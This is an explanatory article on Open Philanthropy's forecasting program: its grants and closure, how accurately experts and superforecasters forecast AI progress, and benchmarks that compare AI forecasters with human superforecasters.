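# Open Philanthropy's forecasting program and its bets on AI forecasting

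## What the program was for, what it paid for and how it ended

Open Philanthropy's forecasting program funded people who put probabilities on future events, researchers who study how to do this well, and projects meant to bring the forecasts to people who make large decisions. Open Philanthropy, an American philanthropic funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, opened the program in January 2024 and closed it on 30 March 2026, by which time it was called the Forecasting Fund. The funder had been paying for forecasting since 2015, and its staff working on risks from AI made forecasting grants of their own, so the program accounts for only part of its spending on forecasting.

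AI mattered to the program as a subject for human forecasters, who tried to judge how fast it would advance and what harm it might do. It also mattered as a technology that might one day do the forecasting.

### Probabilities and how to score them

Open Philanthropy's case for the program, set out in a public description titled *Forecasting*, began with the claim that politicians, officials and managers routinely decide matters affecting millions of people on vague impressions of the future. This makes it hard to establish, after a war or a pandemic, whether the responsible institution could have seen it coming, or whom to trust next time. Numbers help modestly, because anyone can later compare a stated 60% with what happened. Coefficient Giving pointed out that when a writer says "probably", a reader cannot tell whether that means 60% or 90%.

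The program dealt with judgmental forecasting, which means estimating the probability of future events when data alone are not enough. Weather services and trading firms can rely mostly on statistical models because they have large sets of structured data. No such data exist for the effects of an untested technology or the risk of nuclear war, so forecasters have to weigh analogies, trends and particular facts to arrive at a number. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, its 2025 call for projects on AI forecasting, makes this distinction.

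Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. With p for each probability, o for each outcome and N questions, the average is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

and lower is better. Someone who gives 70% to an event that then happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Someone who gave the same event 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster with an average above 0.25 would have done better to profess complete ignorance.

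Squaring the error discourages forecasters from reporting probabilities they don't believe. If a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% to look decisive gives a worse score of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. In general, for a belief q and a stated probability p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

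A good score requires calibration, meaning that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. To score better, the forecaster has to give high probabilities on days when it rains and low ones on days when it doesn't.

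Some people are much better at forecasting than others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock showed that selecting excellent forecasters, training them and pooling their answers improves accuracy, including on elections and geopolitical crises. The generalists with the best records in past forecasting tournaments are called superforecasters. Much of the pooling happens on forecasting platforms, websites that collect and combine many people's probabilities.

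Forecasters can be scored only on questions that resolve, and the program cared most about catastrophes, for which scoring works poorly. If a disaster doesn't happen within the year, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance has a squared error of 0.0001, and one who gave it 0.1% has a squared error of 0.000001. That difference is too small to notice in the average over an ordinary set of questions, yet a government should treat a 1% risk very differently from a 0.1% risk. Coefficient Giving described direct feedback on such risks as "rare or delayed", and the program's largest known award went partly to research on this problem.

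### Two employees and two aims

Before the program existed, Luke Muehlhauser's AI governance team handled forecasting grants. Benjamin Tereick, an economist, joined in August 2023 to lead that grantmaking. He came from the Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford, where, according to Coefficient Giving's *Benjamin Tereick*, he had studied incentives for long-term forecasts and ways to combine forecasts. Javier Prieto moved over from Muehlhauser's team, and he and Tereick were the only full-time staff in January 2024. Tereick (2024) publicly announced the program on 19 February in *New Grantmaking Program*, which set out what they hoped to do.

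The program aimed to get people who make high-stakes decisions to use forecasting, and to produce accurate forecasts on questions that could plausibly change those decisions. Success at one aim does not ensure success at the other, because decision-makers may not read accurate forecasts, or may consult ones that are little better than guesswork.

A forecast can also be accurate and address an important subject without being useful. When a candidate's chance of winning an important election rises from 45% to 60%, most people don't know what to do differently. Coefficient Giving therefore put more hope in conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if a specific event happens or a government adopts a specific policy. Its example was forecasting emissions under a particular carbon tax.

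Open Philanthropy also used forecasts in its own work. Its grantmakers had long attached predictions to the grants they approved, and Tereick's team ran that internal system alongside its grantmaking. In the comments on the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tereick confirmed that past forecasting grants had partly served to inform Open Philanthropy's decisions, and said he expected future ones to do so too.

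In the announcement, Tereick said he was uncertain which type of project was most promising. He expected the program to fund a variety of approaches and to keep supporting research and the forecasting community as groundwork. When sceptical readers questioned him, he agreed that judgmental forecasting had been less successful than one might have expected ten years earlier. He suspected a free-rider problem. Working out how to make such forecasts useful is expensive, and whoever pays for it cannot keep the benefits to themselves, so the forecasts may be valuable even though no large industry has grown around them. He also noted that forecasting had received only about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending, and thought this unlikely to change dramatically.

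The program lasted a little over two years. Tereick had expected that it would take five to ten years before anyone could call the area a success, and that thinking hard about forecasting's value to decision-makers would have to play a crucial part.

The program's focus narrowed over time. At the launch, Tereick and Prieto were looking for projects in both global health and catastrophic risk, although their team was administratively on the catastrophic-risk side. Open Philanthropy's later program description put existential and global catastrophic risks first, and by the 2025 call the fund was mainly interested in AI and biosecurity.

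### The grants

The largest award before the program began went to the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) at the University of Maryland. Open Philanthropy funded two forecasting platforms there to help answer policymakers' questions, and Muehlhauser was the grant's investigator. Good Ventures, the foundation that has financed much of Open Philanthropy's giving, dates the grant to September 2021 in its listing *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security*.

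Open Philanthropy first supported Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast world events, in July 2019. It later mentioned this support without giving an amount. Three more grants followed. The 2022 grant was meant to give Open Philanthropy, its grantees and others better tools for planning against extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus*. The 2023 grant was meant to make forecasts in the same fields more accurate and better calibrated, according to a second Good Ventures entry with the same title. By the time of the 2024 grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus*, the new forecasting program had taken responsibility for the platform.

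Research money went overwhelmingly to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded and where he was chief scientist. Open Philanthropy had paid for his planning work in October 2021, then gave FRI a first large sum to test forecasting techniques and build a new platform. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* describes the second sum, given under the program for work on estimating existential risks, the methodological problems with such estimates, and the search for early warning signs.

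The program's other awards were smaller. One was a gift to the RAND Corporation, the American policy research organisation, to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* records that Matheny put it towards a forecasting platform for professional forecasters and RAND's own staff. Open Philanthropy also supported Sage, which makes software for making and practising forecasts, such as Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions. Two companies received money for AI work. Open Philanthropy's *Mantic* records funding for Mantic to improve the forecasting ability of language models and apply it to AI governance. Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch*, which copies the funder's text, records funding for FutureSearch to automate the writing of forecasting questions.

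Meanwhile, the staff responsible for AI risk were funding forecasting from their own budget. Open Philanthropy paid for a panel of AI experts to forecast dangerous capabilities. The grant page calls the organisation behind the panel the "Forecasting Research Initiative", which is evidently FRI. Through a separate call for benchmarks of AI agents, it also paid Metaculus to run tournaments between language models and humans.

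| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Team responsible | Grant listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2019 | — | Early support | Before the program | Open Philanthropy |
| ARLIS | September 2021 | $7,993,780 | Two forecasting platforms | AI governance | Open Philanthropy |
| Metaculus | May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Platform and services | AI governance | Good Ventures |
| FRI | December 2022 | $6,305,675 | Research and a new platform | AI governance | Open Philanthropy |
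| Metaculus | April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Platform | AI governance | Good Ventures |
| Metaculus | April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Platform | Forecasting program | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | August 2024 | $3,400,000 | Platform | Forecasting program | Good Ventures |
| Mantic | September 2024 | $610,000 | AI forecasters | Forecasting program | Open Philanthropy |
| Sage | Undated | $550,000 | Software tools | Forecasting program | Open Philanthropy |
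| FRI | February 2025 | $10,080,000 | Research | Forecasting program | Open Philanthropy |
| FutureSearch | May 2025 | $356,000 | Automated question writing | Forecasting program | Longterm Wiki |
| FRI | Undated | $1,071,000 | Expert panel on AI progress | AI risk | Open Philanthropy |
| Metaculus | Undated | $532,400 | Tournaments between AI models and humans | AI risk | Open Philanthropy |

These grants total $40.55 million, excluding the AI risk team's $1.6 million. Of that total, $22.80 million predates the program. The grants divide as follows, in millions of dollars.

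| Kind of work | Before the program | During the program | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | 16.49 (72%) | 6.15 (35%) | 22.64 (56%) |
| Research | 6.31 (28%) | 10.08 (57%) | 16.39 (40%) |
| Tools and AI forecasting | 0 | 1.52 (9%) | 1.52 (4%) |
| Total | 22.80 | 17.75 | 40.55 |

The apparent shift from platforms to research is due to one recipient, FRI. Without its 2025 award, platforms would make up 80% of the program's spending in the table, a larger share than before. The categories are also rough, since FRI's 2022 money paid for a platform too. The clearer pattern is that FRI and Metaculus together received about two-thirds of the $40.55 million.

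These sums are minimums. In an undated count from before it changed its name, Open Philanthropy listed 31 forecasting grants worth more than $44 million. That count probably includes older awards, because the funder relabelled some of them as forecasting after the program launched. The relabelling also makes it hard to classify three small awards to FRI, worth $285,000 together, which the totals leave out. FRI received $60,000 to analyse accuracy in large forecasting competitions, a $75,000 prize for its write-up of its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and $150,000 for a project with forecasters who disagreed about AI.

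### What became of INFER

The ARLIS money funded INFER, short for Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk. INFER grew out of Foretell, a crowd forecasting site at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On 31 January 2022, ARLIS's chief scientist told Foretell's users that they were now part of a larger effort (Russell, 2022, *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*). ARLIS ran INFER with Cultivate Labs, the company that built the site.

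According to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the plan called for separate platforms for people inside and outside the US government. The public one opened first, and in its first year more than 2,500 users made over 33,000 forecasts. In *A look back at 2022 and where we’re headed* (2022), INFER promised an internal site for the whole government in 2023. But RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), in its account of INFER's history, mentioned only the public site and a goal of expanding to classified ones. The internal site was arguably the more important half of the grant, since policymakers inside government were the intended users, but there is less public information about it.

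According to *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024), RAND took over INFER in February 2024 and relaunched it that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. It aimed to become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions. Open Philanthropy's $3.4 million gift came in August, between the takeover and the relaunch. Good Ventures' entry for the gift does not name INFER, but the timing and purpose suggest that the money paid for INFER's successor. If so, Open Philanthropy put about $11.4 million into this line of platforms.

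RAND has since shut the platform down. A read-only archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative remains. It lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions, 298 of them scored. Forecasters wrote 183,752 rationales, nearly one for every forecast. In the archive, RAND gives no date or reason for the shutdown and does not connect it with the end of the Forecasting Fund.

### The closure

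The fund had planned grants of $8–10 million through its call for AI forecasting projects, which had a deadline of 6 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding the fund down. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to support fewer projects than it had originally announced.

The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving said it would "continue to make key forecasting grants through other funds", and gave Navigating Transformative AI, its fund for work on advanced AI, as an example. It did not say which grants.

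Coefficient Giving gave no reason in its February or March notice. Critics dispute whether the money did any good, most bluntly in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, but Coefficient Giving did not mention that dispute in either notice.

The expert panel and the Metaculus tournaments were already funded through an AI budget, but forecasting no longer has a budget of its own. A proposal to forecast AI capabilities fits easily into a fund for work on AI, while one on global health or on forecasting in general needs funding from elsewhere. FRI's February 2025 award covers three years, so it runs until early 2028.

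## How accurate the funded forecasts about AI have been

People who forecast AI progress for Open Philanthropy's grantees have mostly underestimated it. Most of the evidence comes from FRI, which held a large tournament in 2022, published a study of AI and biological risk in 2025, and has surveyed a panel of AI experts since June 2025. FRI has also found wide disagreement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and its work has resolved very little of that disagreement.

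### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, more than a year before the forecasting program opened, so the tournament can't be credited to the program. It also predates FRI's first large grant, though Open Philanthropy had by then given $275,000 for planning. FRI counted 80 experts and 89 superforecasters among the participants. It wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast accurately over a few years tend to hold a particular view of the long-run risks.

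Each participant began by forecasting alone. FRI then put superforecasters and experts into separate online teams. After the teams had discussed the questions, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate, and everyone submitted forecasts again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this sequence and uses the results to estimate the danger of biological catastrophes.

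Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for accuracy until then, so FRI instead paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and who also correctly predicted what the other participants would forecast. It is still unknown whether either skill correlates with accuracy about the distant future. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk.

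The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave the overall results. A catastrophe here means at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The estimates Longterm Wiki reports for extinction caused by AI alone differ by a factor of eight.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
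| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Some later blamed the format. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, after the arguments had faded from memory. Another doubted that people could work through such complicated disagreements in comment threads, and a third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

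The experts' figures call for particular caution. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The way people state small probabilities also matters. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when respondents answered in odds instead of percentages. An FRI employee expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, but as a reader replied, an effect a thousand times weaker would still change the estimates enormously.

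FRI later used one of Open Philanthropy's smaller grants to bring together 22 people from the two camps. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. FRI asked them to find the questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their estimates. That is more promising than having them try again to persuade each other.

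### What happened to the short-run forecasts

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Participants had badly underestimated AI on four. Three concerned benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI systems. MATH consists of competition mathematics, MMLU covers knowledge across many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The fourth asked when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had placed on what happened.

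| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but still poorly. If the Olympiad result were treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts would get a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

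Across all the resolved questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but neither beat two crude formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend formula. FRI pointed out that many questions favoured the formulas because they dealt with rare events that didn't happen or with quantities that change slowly.

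The climate results weaken the case for preferring experts to superforecasters. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also less accurate on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They seem to have expected more progress from the technologies in their own fields, which made them more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate. Their AI results may therefore reflect that optimism rather than an ability to tell which technologies would advance quickly.

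### A panel that forecasts every month

FRI's next large effort, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and should run through 2028. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledged funding from Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls but did not say which Open Philanthropy team provided it. The AI risk team's grant for an expert panel fits LEAP's description, so crediting LEAP to the forecasting program alone would be a mistake.

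The panel started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same surveys. For quantities, panellists give a middle estimate and a range, and explain their reasoning in writing. Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

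In the first three surveys, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4%, and AI to use 7% of the country's electricity. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might occupy a doctoral student for days, was a score of 75% by 2030. Experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* put the panel's estimate for 2030 at 20%. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

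Progress on FrontierMath was much faster than forecast. Models had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

Software forecasts had a similar problem. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported how close this result came to the year-end forecast.

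These early results somewhat exaggerate the panel's caution, because a forecast for 2030 that was too low is proved wrong as soon as AI passes it, which could be in 2026, while one that was too high stays open until 2030. The optimists could still be wrong on the slower-moving questions about jobs, electricity and working hours, and a full set of scores would have to include them.

How a forecasting question resolves can depend on its wording as well as on events. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute explained in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) that the suspension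 did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had to reword one of its headline results. It had described three scenarios for AI up to 2030 and reported that experts gave the fastest a 23% chance. But it had asked them what share of panellists would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality, so the 23% is a predicted share of votes, not the probability of rapid progress. A reader commenting on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that someone 51% sure that 30% of the panel would choose a scenario and someone 99% sure of it would both answer 30%.

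### Biological risk

FRI published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* on 1 July 2025, a few months after receiving its largest award from the program, so earlier money probably paid for much of the work. Forty-six biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters estimated how likely a large human-caused epidemic would be if AI reached particular levels of ability. One such level was matching a leading team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. They thought AI abilities of this kind would make such an epidemic two to five times as likely.

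The forecasters expected AI to reach the threshold around 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI had already reached it in early 2025, before the study came out. The predicted date was therefore about five years too late.

The forecast of risk is harder to check, because large human-caused epidemics are so rare that a few years without one would not show whether the risk had stayed the same or become five times higher. A model's good score on a laboratory test also doesn't prove that it can help someone do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is some evidence against a large immediate increase in risk from beginners, but it doesn't show how much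 AI helps people with training.

### Generalists or specialists

The forecaster Eli Lifland had questioned the reliance on superforecasters before most of these results came out. Commenting on Tereick's announcement of the program, he argued that superforecasters' strengths depend more on how specialised and complicated a question is than on its time horizon. He thought people were wrong to attribute those strengths to the short time horizons of the questions. No one would ask a superforecaster instead of a chess expert for the best move in a chess game, whereas geopolitics suits a well-read generalist. Lifland was unsure where long-range questions about AI fell between the two.

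He also thought the title of superforecaster meant less than its admirers supposed, because only the few people willing to make a hundred forecasts on a website compete for it. He guessed that 30–60% of full-time AI safety workers could earn it if they put in the time.

The XPT's AI questions support him, because experts gave two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters to what happened. Todd's review also found that AI experts had done better than superforecasters, though both groups had expected slower progress than occurred. LEAP supports him much less. By the spring of 2026, its superforecasters expected more danger than its experts did, and faster progress on several questions.

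| Forecast in 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
| Most panellists agree that AI can outperform skilled professionals across non-physical jobs, if this happens by 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% |

LEAP's experts are a broader group than the XPT's, which could explain part of the reversal. But among panellists who answered the same question about AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, superforecasters raised their estimates about twice as much as experts did. The kind of expertise seems to matter little, since FRI found about as many significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists as chance would produce.

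As a remedy, Lifland proposed recruiting people who know about AI and also have an exceptional forecasting record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* includes a suggestive case. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and regularly ranks among the top forecasters, came 14th out of 421 entrants in the contest it covers, though one person's result cannot establish much. Further tournaments might supply more evidence if enough people entered, but Lifland recalled that a Metaculus tournament on AI had attracted few forecasters and had not been much fun.

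Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, largely accepts the criticism of the forecasts' accuracy. He has said that the typical experts and superforecasters in FRI's studies underwhelmed him with their forecasts of AI capabilities and often underestimated progress. He considers this worth documenting because governments consult experts like these anyway, but says it would be much more helpful to identify the experts people should trust. FRI is using LEAP to look for them. Rosenberg also wants to recruit more forecasters who expect AI to transform society soon, because the panels have included too few of them to test that view fairly against predictions of more gradual change.

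His defence of documentation is reasonable. A minister who knows that distinguished panels have repeatedly expected AI capabilities to arrive years later than they did can adjust for that, but would still need to know how much to adjust and for which kinds of question.

### What this says about catastrophe

Other critics go further than Lifland and call the superforecasters' extinction estimates plainly wrong. One called a 1% chance of extinction from AI ludicrous, and thought that advice based on such numbers might have made AI companies' safety policies worse. The superforecasters' 1% was for extinction from all causes. Their estimate for AI was 0.38%, which the critic would presumably object to even more.

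The resolved questions don't show which estimates of long-run risk are more accurate. FRI divided XPT participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and found no significant relationship between accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. This weakens the argument for trusting the low estimates because of superforecasters' records, but it doesn't support the high estimates either.

Even a much longer wait would barely help. Suppose someone finds the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally credible, and AI has not caused human extinction by 2100. The first estimate gave that outcome a 97% chance, the second 99.62%. By Bayes' rule, confidence in the superforecasters' figure should rise from 50% to

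0.9962 / (0.9962 + 0.97) = 50.7%.

In the XPT, the participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators, so those questions can do little to separate the two camps. The organisers suspected that people rely more on their existing beliefs when the risk of an embarrassing correction is more distant, and noted that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts only for the long run. A believer could reply that it is consistent to agree with the other camp about the next few years and still expect humans to lose control of AI decades later.

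Short-run results bear on risk indirectly, as evidence of how fast AI is progressing. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Anyone who accepts both estimates should become more worried when AI systems reach benchmark scores sooner than forecast, though the scores are not evidence that the estimates are correct.

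More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The XPT's two groups did differ on this question, with experts giving it a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

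## Tests of AI systems as forecasters

The forecasting program's last large plan was to have AI systems make the forecasts. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and needs weeks to work on a problem. Prediction markets cover only a small selection of popular questions. An AI forecaster can answer any question quickly and cheaply. By the summer of 2026, the best ones were about as accurate as superforecasters on questions that resolve within months. It is much less clear how good they are on the rare catastrophes and policy choices that mattered most to the program.

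### The 2025 call for proposals

The call had two parts, "AI for forecasting" and "AI for sound reasoning". The fund planned to spend $8–10 million across both, typically giving a project $100,000 to $1 million for six months to two years.

In the forecasting half, Coefficient Giving wanted AI forecasters and tools for related tasks, such as writing new questions to train AI forecasters, explaining the reasoning behind a probability, or breaking a vague question about a policy's overall effect into several whose answers can be checked against events. In the sound-reasoning half, it wanted tests of whether AI models are truthful, consistent and aware of their own limitations, as well as tools such as fact-checkers. It was more confident about forecasting and expected to fund more of it.

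The case for AI forecasters rested on their low cost and fast improvement. They don't get tired and can handle many questions at once. Several studies had found models of GPT-4o's generation about as accurate as average human forecasters, and accuracy was rising with the computing power used in training. Coefficient Giving thought that if this continued, frontier models might match superforecasters before 2030, even without special training in forecasting. But if general progress in AI was going to produce accurate forecasters anyway, there was little reason to spend charitable money on accuracy and more reason to spend it on tools that make forecasts useful.

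These grants might also speed up AI capabilities, for example by producing training data or giving companies another benchmark to compete on. Coefficient Giving replied that the sums were modest and that the projects would mostly apply models to particular tasks. It expected the benefits of better calibration and transparency to outweigh any harm from acceleration. The point about scale is persuasive, since $10 million is very little compared with what AI companies spend. The concern about benchmarks was also reasonable. xAI and Google DeepMind later entered FRI's forecasting benchmark, though their participation alone doesn't show that the benchmark changed how they build their models.

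Coefficient Giving expected the fund's closure to reduce the number of awards, but its page for the call doesn't give the size of the reduction or list any winners.

### How ForecastBench works

FRI built its benchmark, ForecastBench, with researchers from New York University and the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy gave FRI $100,000 to work on such a benchmark with Jacob Steinhardt's lab. The money came through a call for benchmarks of AI agents, part of Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, rather than from its forecasting program. In *ForecastBench* (2025), Karger, Bastani and colleagues thanked Open Philanthropy for a grant that would keep the benchmark running until at least mid-2027, but they did not identify the grant.

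Earlier tests mostly used past events that were thought to be too recent to appear in the model's training data. The answers could still leak, because estimates of when a model's training data end can be wrong, later training can add newer facts, and a model with web search might find the answers online. FRI avoids this by asking only about events that haven't happened yet.

This precaution affects which results are believable. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* reported that its AI system had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, scoring 0.108 to their 0.111. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, that result came from two rounds of questions that had already resolved. The system's developers acknowledged possible leaks in 1.65% of search results. They also tested it on 64 live markets, too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

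Half of ForecastBench's questions, which FRI calls market questions, come from existing forecasting platforms, including Metaculus, Polymarket and INFER, the platform that Open Philanthropy funded at ARLIS. Software generates the other half, the dataset questions, by filling in templates from regularly updated statistics. One such question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Forecasters answer dataset questions for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. FRI scores each of these answers when the figures become available, and scores market questions when the platform resolves them.

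FRI collected the human forecasts in July 2024 from 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, who answered questions from a set of 200. It used each group's median answer. The superforecasters had nine days and could discuss the questions with each other for roughly the second half.

In the first published results, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the public 0.121 (lower is better). The best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 with the crowd's forecast in its prompt on market questions. The best model without those forecasts scored 0.136. Karger and colleagues estimated how much computing power a developer would need to train a model that matched superforecasters, but the top of their range was almost 900 times the bottom.

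### Catching up with the superforecasters

Newer models answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered in 2024, so FRI has to correct for difficulty. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus worked through the calculation in *The Copier Line* (2026). For a market question, FRI subtracts the squared error of the market's own price from the forecaster's squared error. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. The minus sign means they beat the market. FRI then adds back the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769 in August 2026, and converts the result to an index on which higher is better:

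100 × (1 − √(−0.0173 + 0.0769)) = 75.6

Answering 50% to everything would earn about 50.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that in January 2026 superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of progress at the recent rate. They also projected when AI would catch up, and it did so slightly earlier than projected in every category.

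| Parity with superforecasters | Projection in January 2026 | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset questions | June 2026 | May 2026 |
| Market questions | August 2026 | Late June 2026 |
| Overall | November 2026 | July 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the July result and named systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and Cassi, a forecasting company whose system was the most accurate. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. By 11 August, Cassi had an index of 76.6 on market questions, one point above the superforecasters. Coefficient Giving's "before 2030" prediction therefore came true more than three years before 2030, at least on this test.

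Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that FRI was comparing constantly improving machines with people who had last forecast two years earlier. FRI had acknowledged that its statistical correction grows less reliable with time, and planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in the fall of 2026. The correction also makes it hard to compare scores from different months. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters' market index at 80.3. Their forecasts have not changed, but the index has since fallen by almost five points because the average question in the pool became harder.

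Market prices are a bigger complication. FRI shows humans and most AI systems the price from ten days before the deadline. Someone who copied it would have had an index of 70.9 in August, and three-quarters of the leaderboard's entries did no better. FRI's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both did better than copying the price would have, but once Dominus allowed for the 527 comparisons, no forecaster demonstrably beat the market. If an official asks about something nobody is betting on, there is no price to give the AI, so its accuracy on market questions may be a poor guide to its accuracy on such questions.

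### Bots against professionals

Metaculus began its own contests in July 2024. Developers enter automated forecasters, or bots, and a team of professional human forecasters ("Pros") answers some of the same questions. In *Launching the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, Metaculus promised four quarterly contests with $30,000 in prizes each. OpenAI and Anthropic donated credits for using their models. The Open Philanthropy grant for contests between AI models and humans came from the same funding call as ForecastBench's $100,000.

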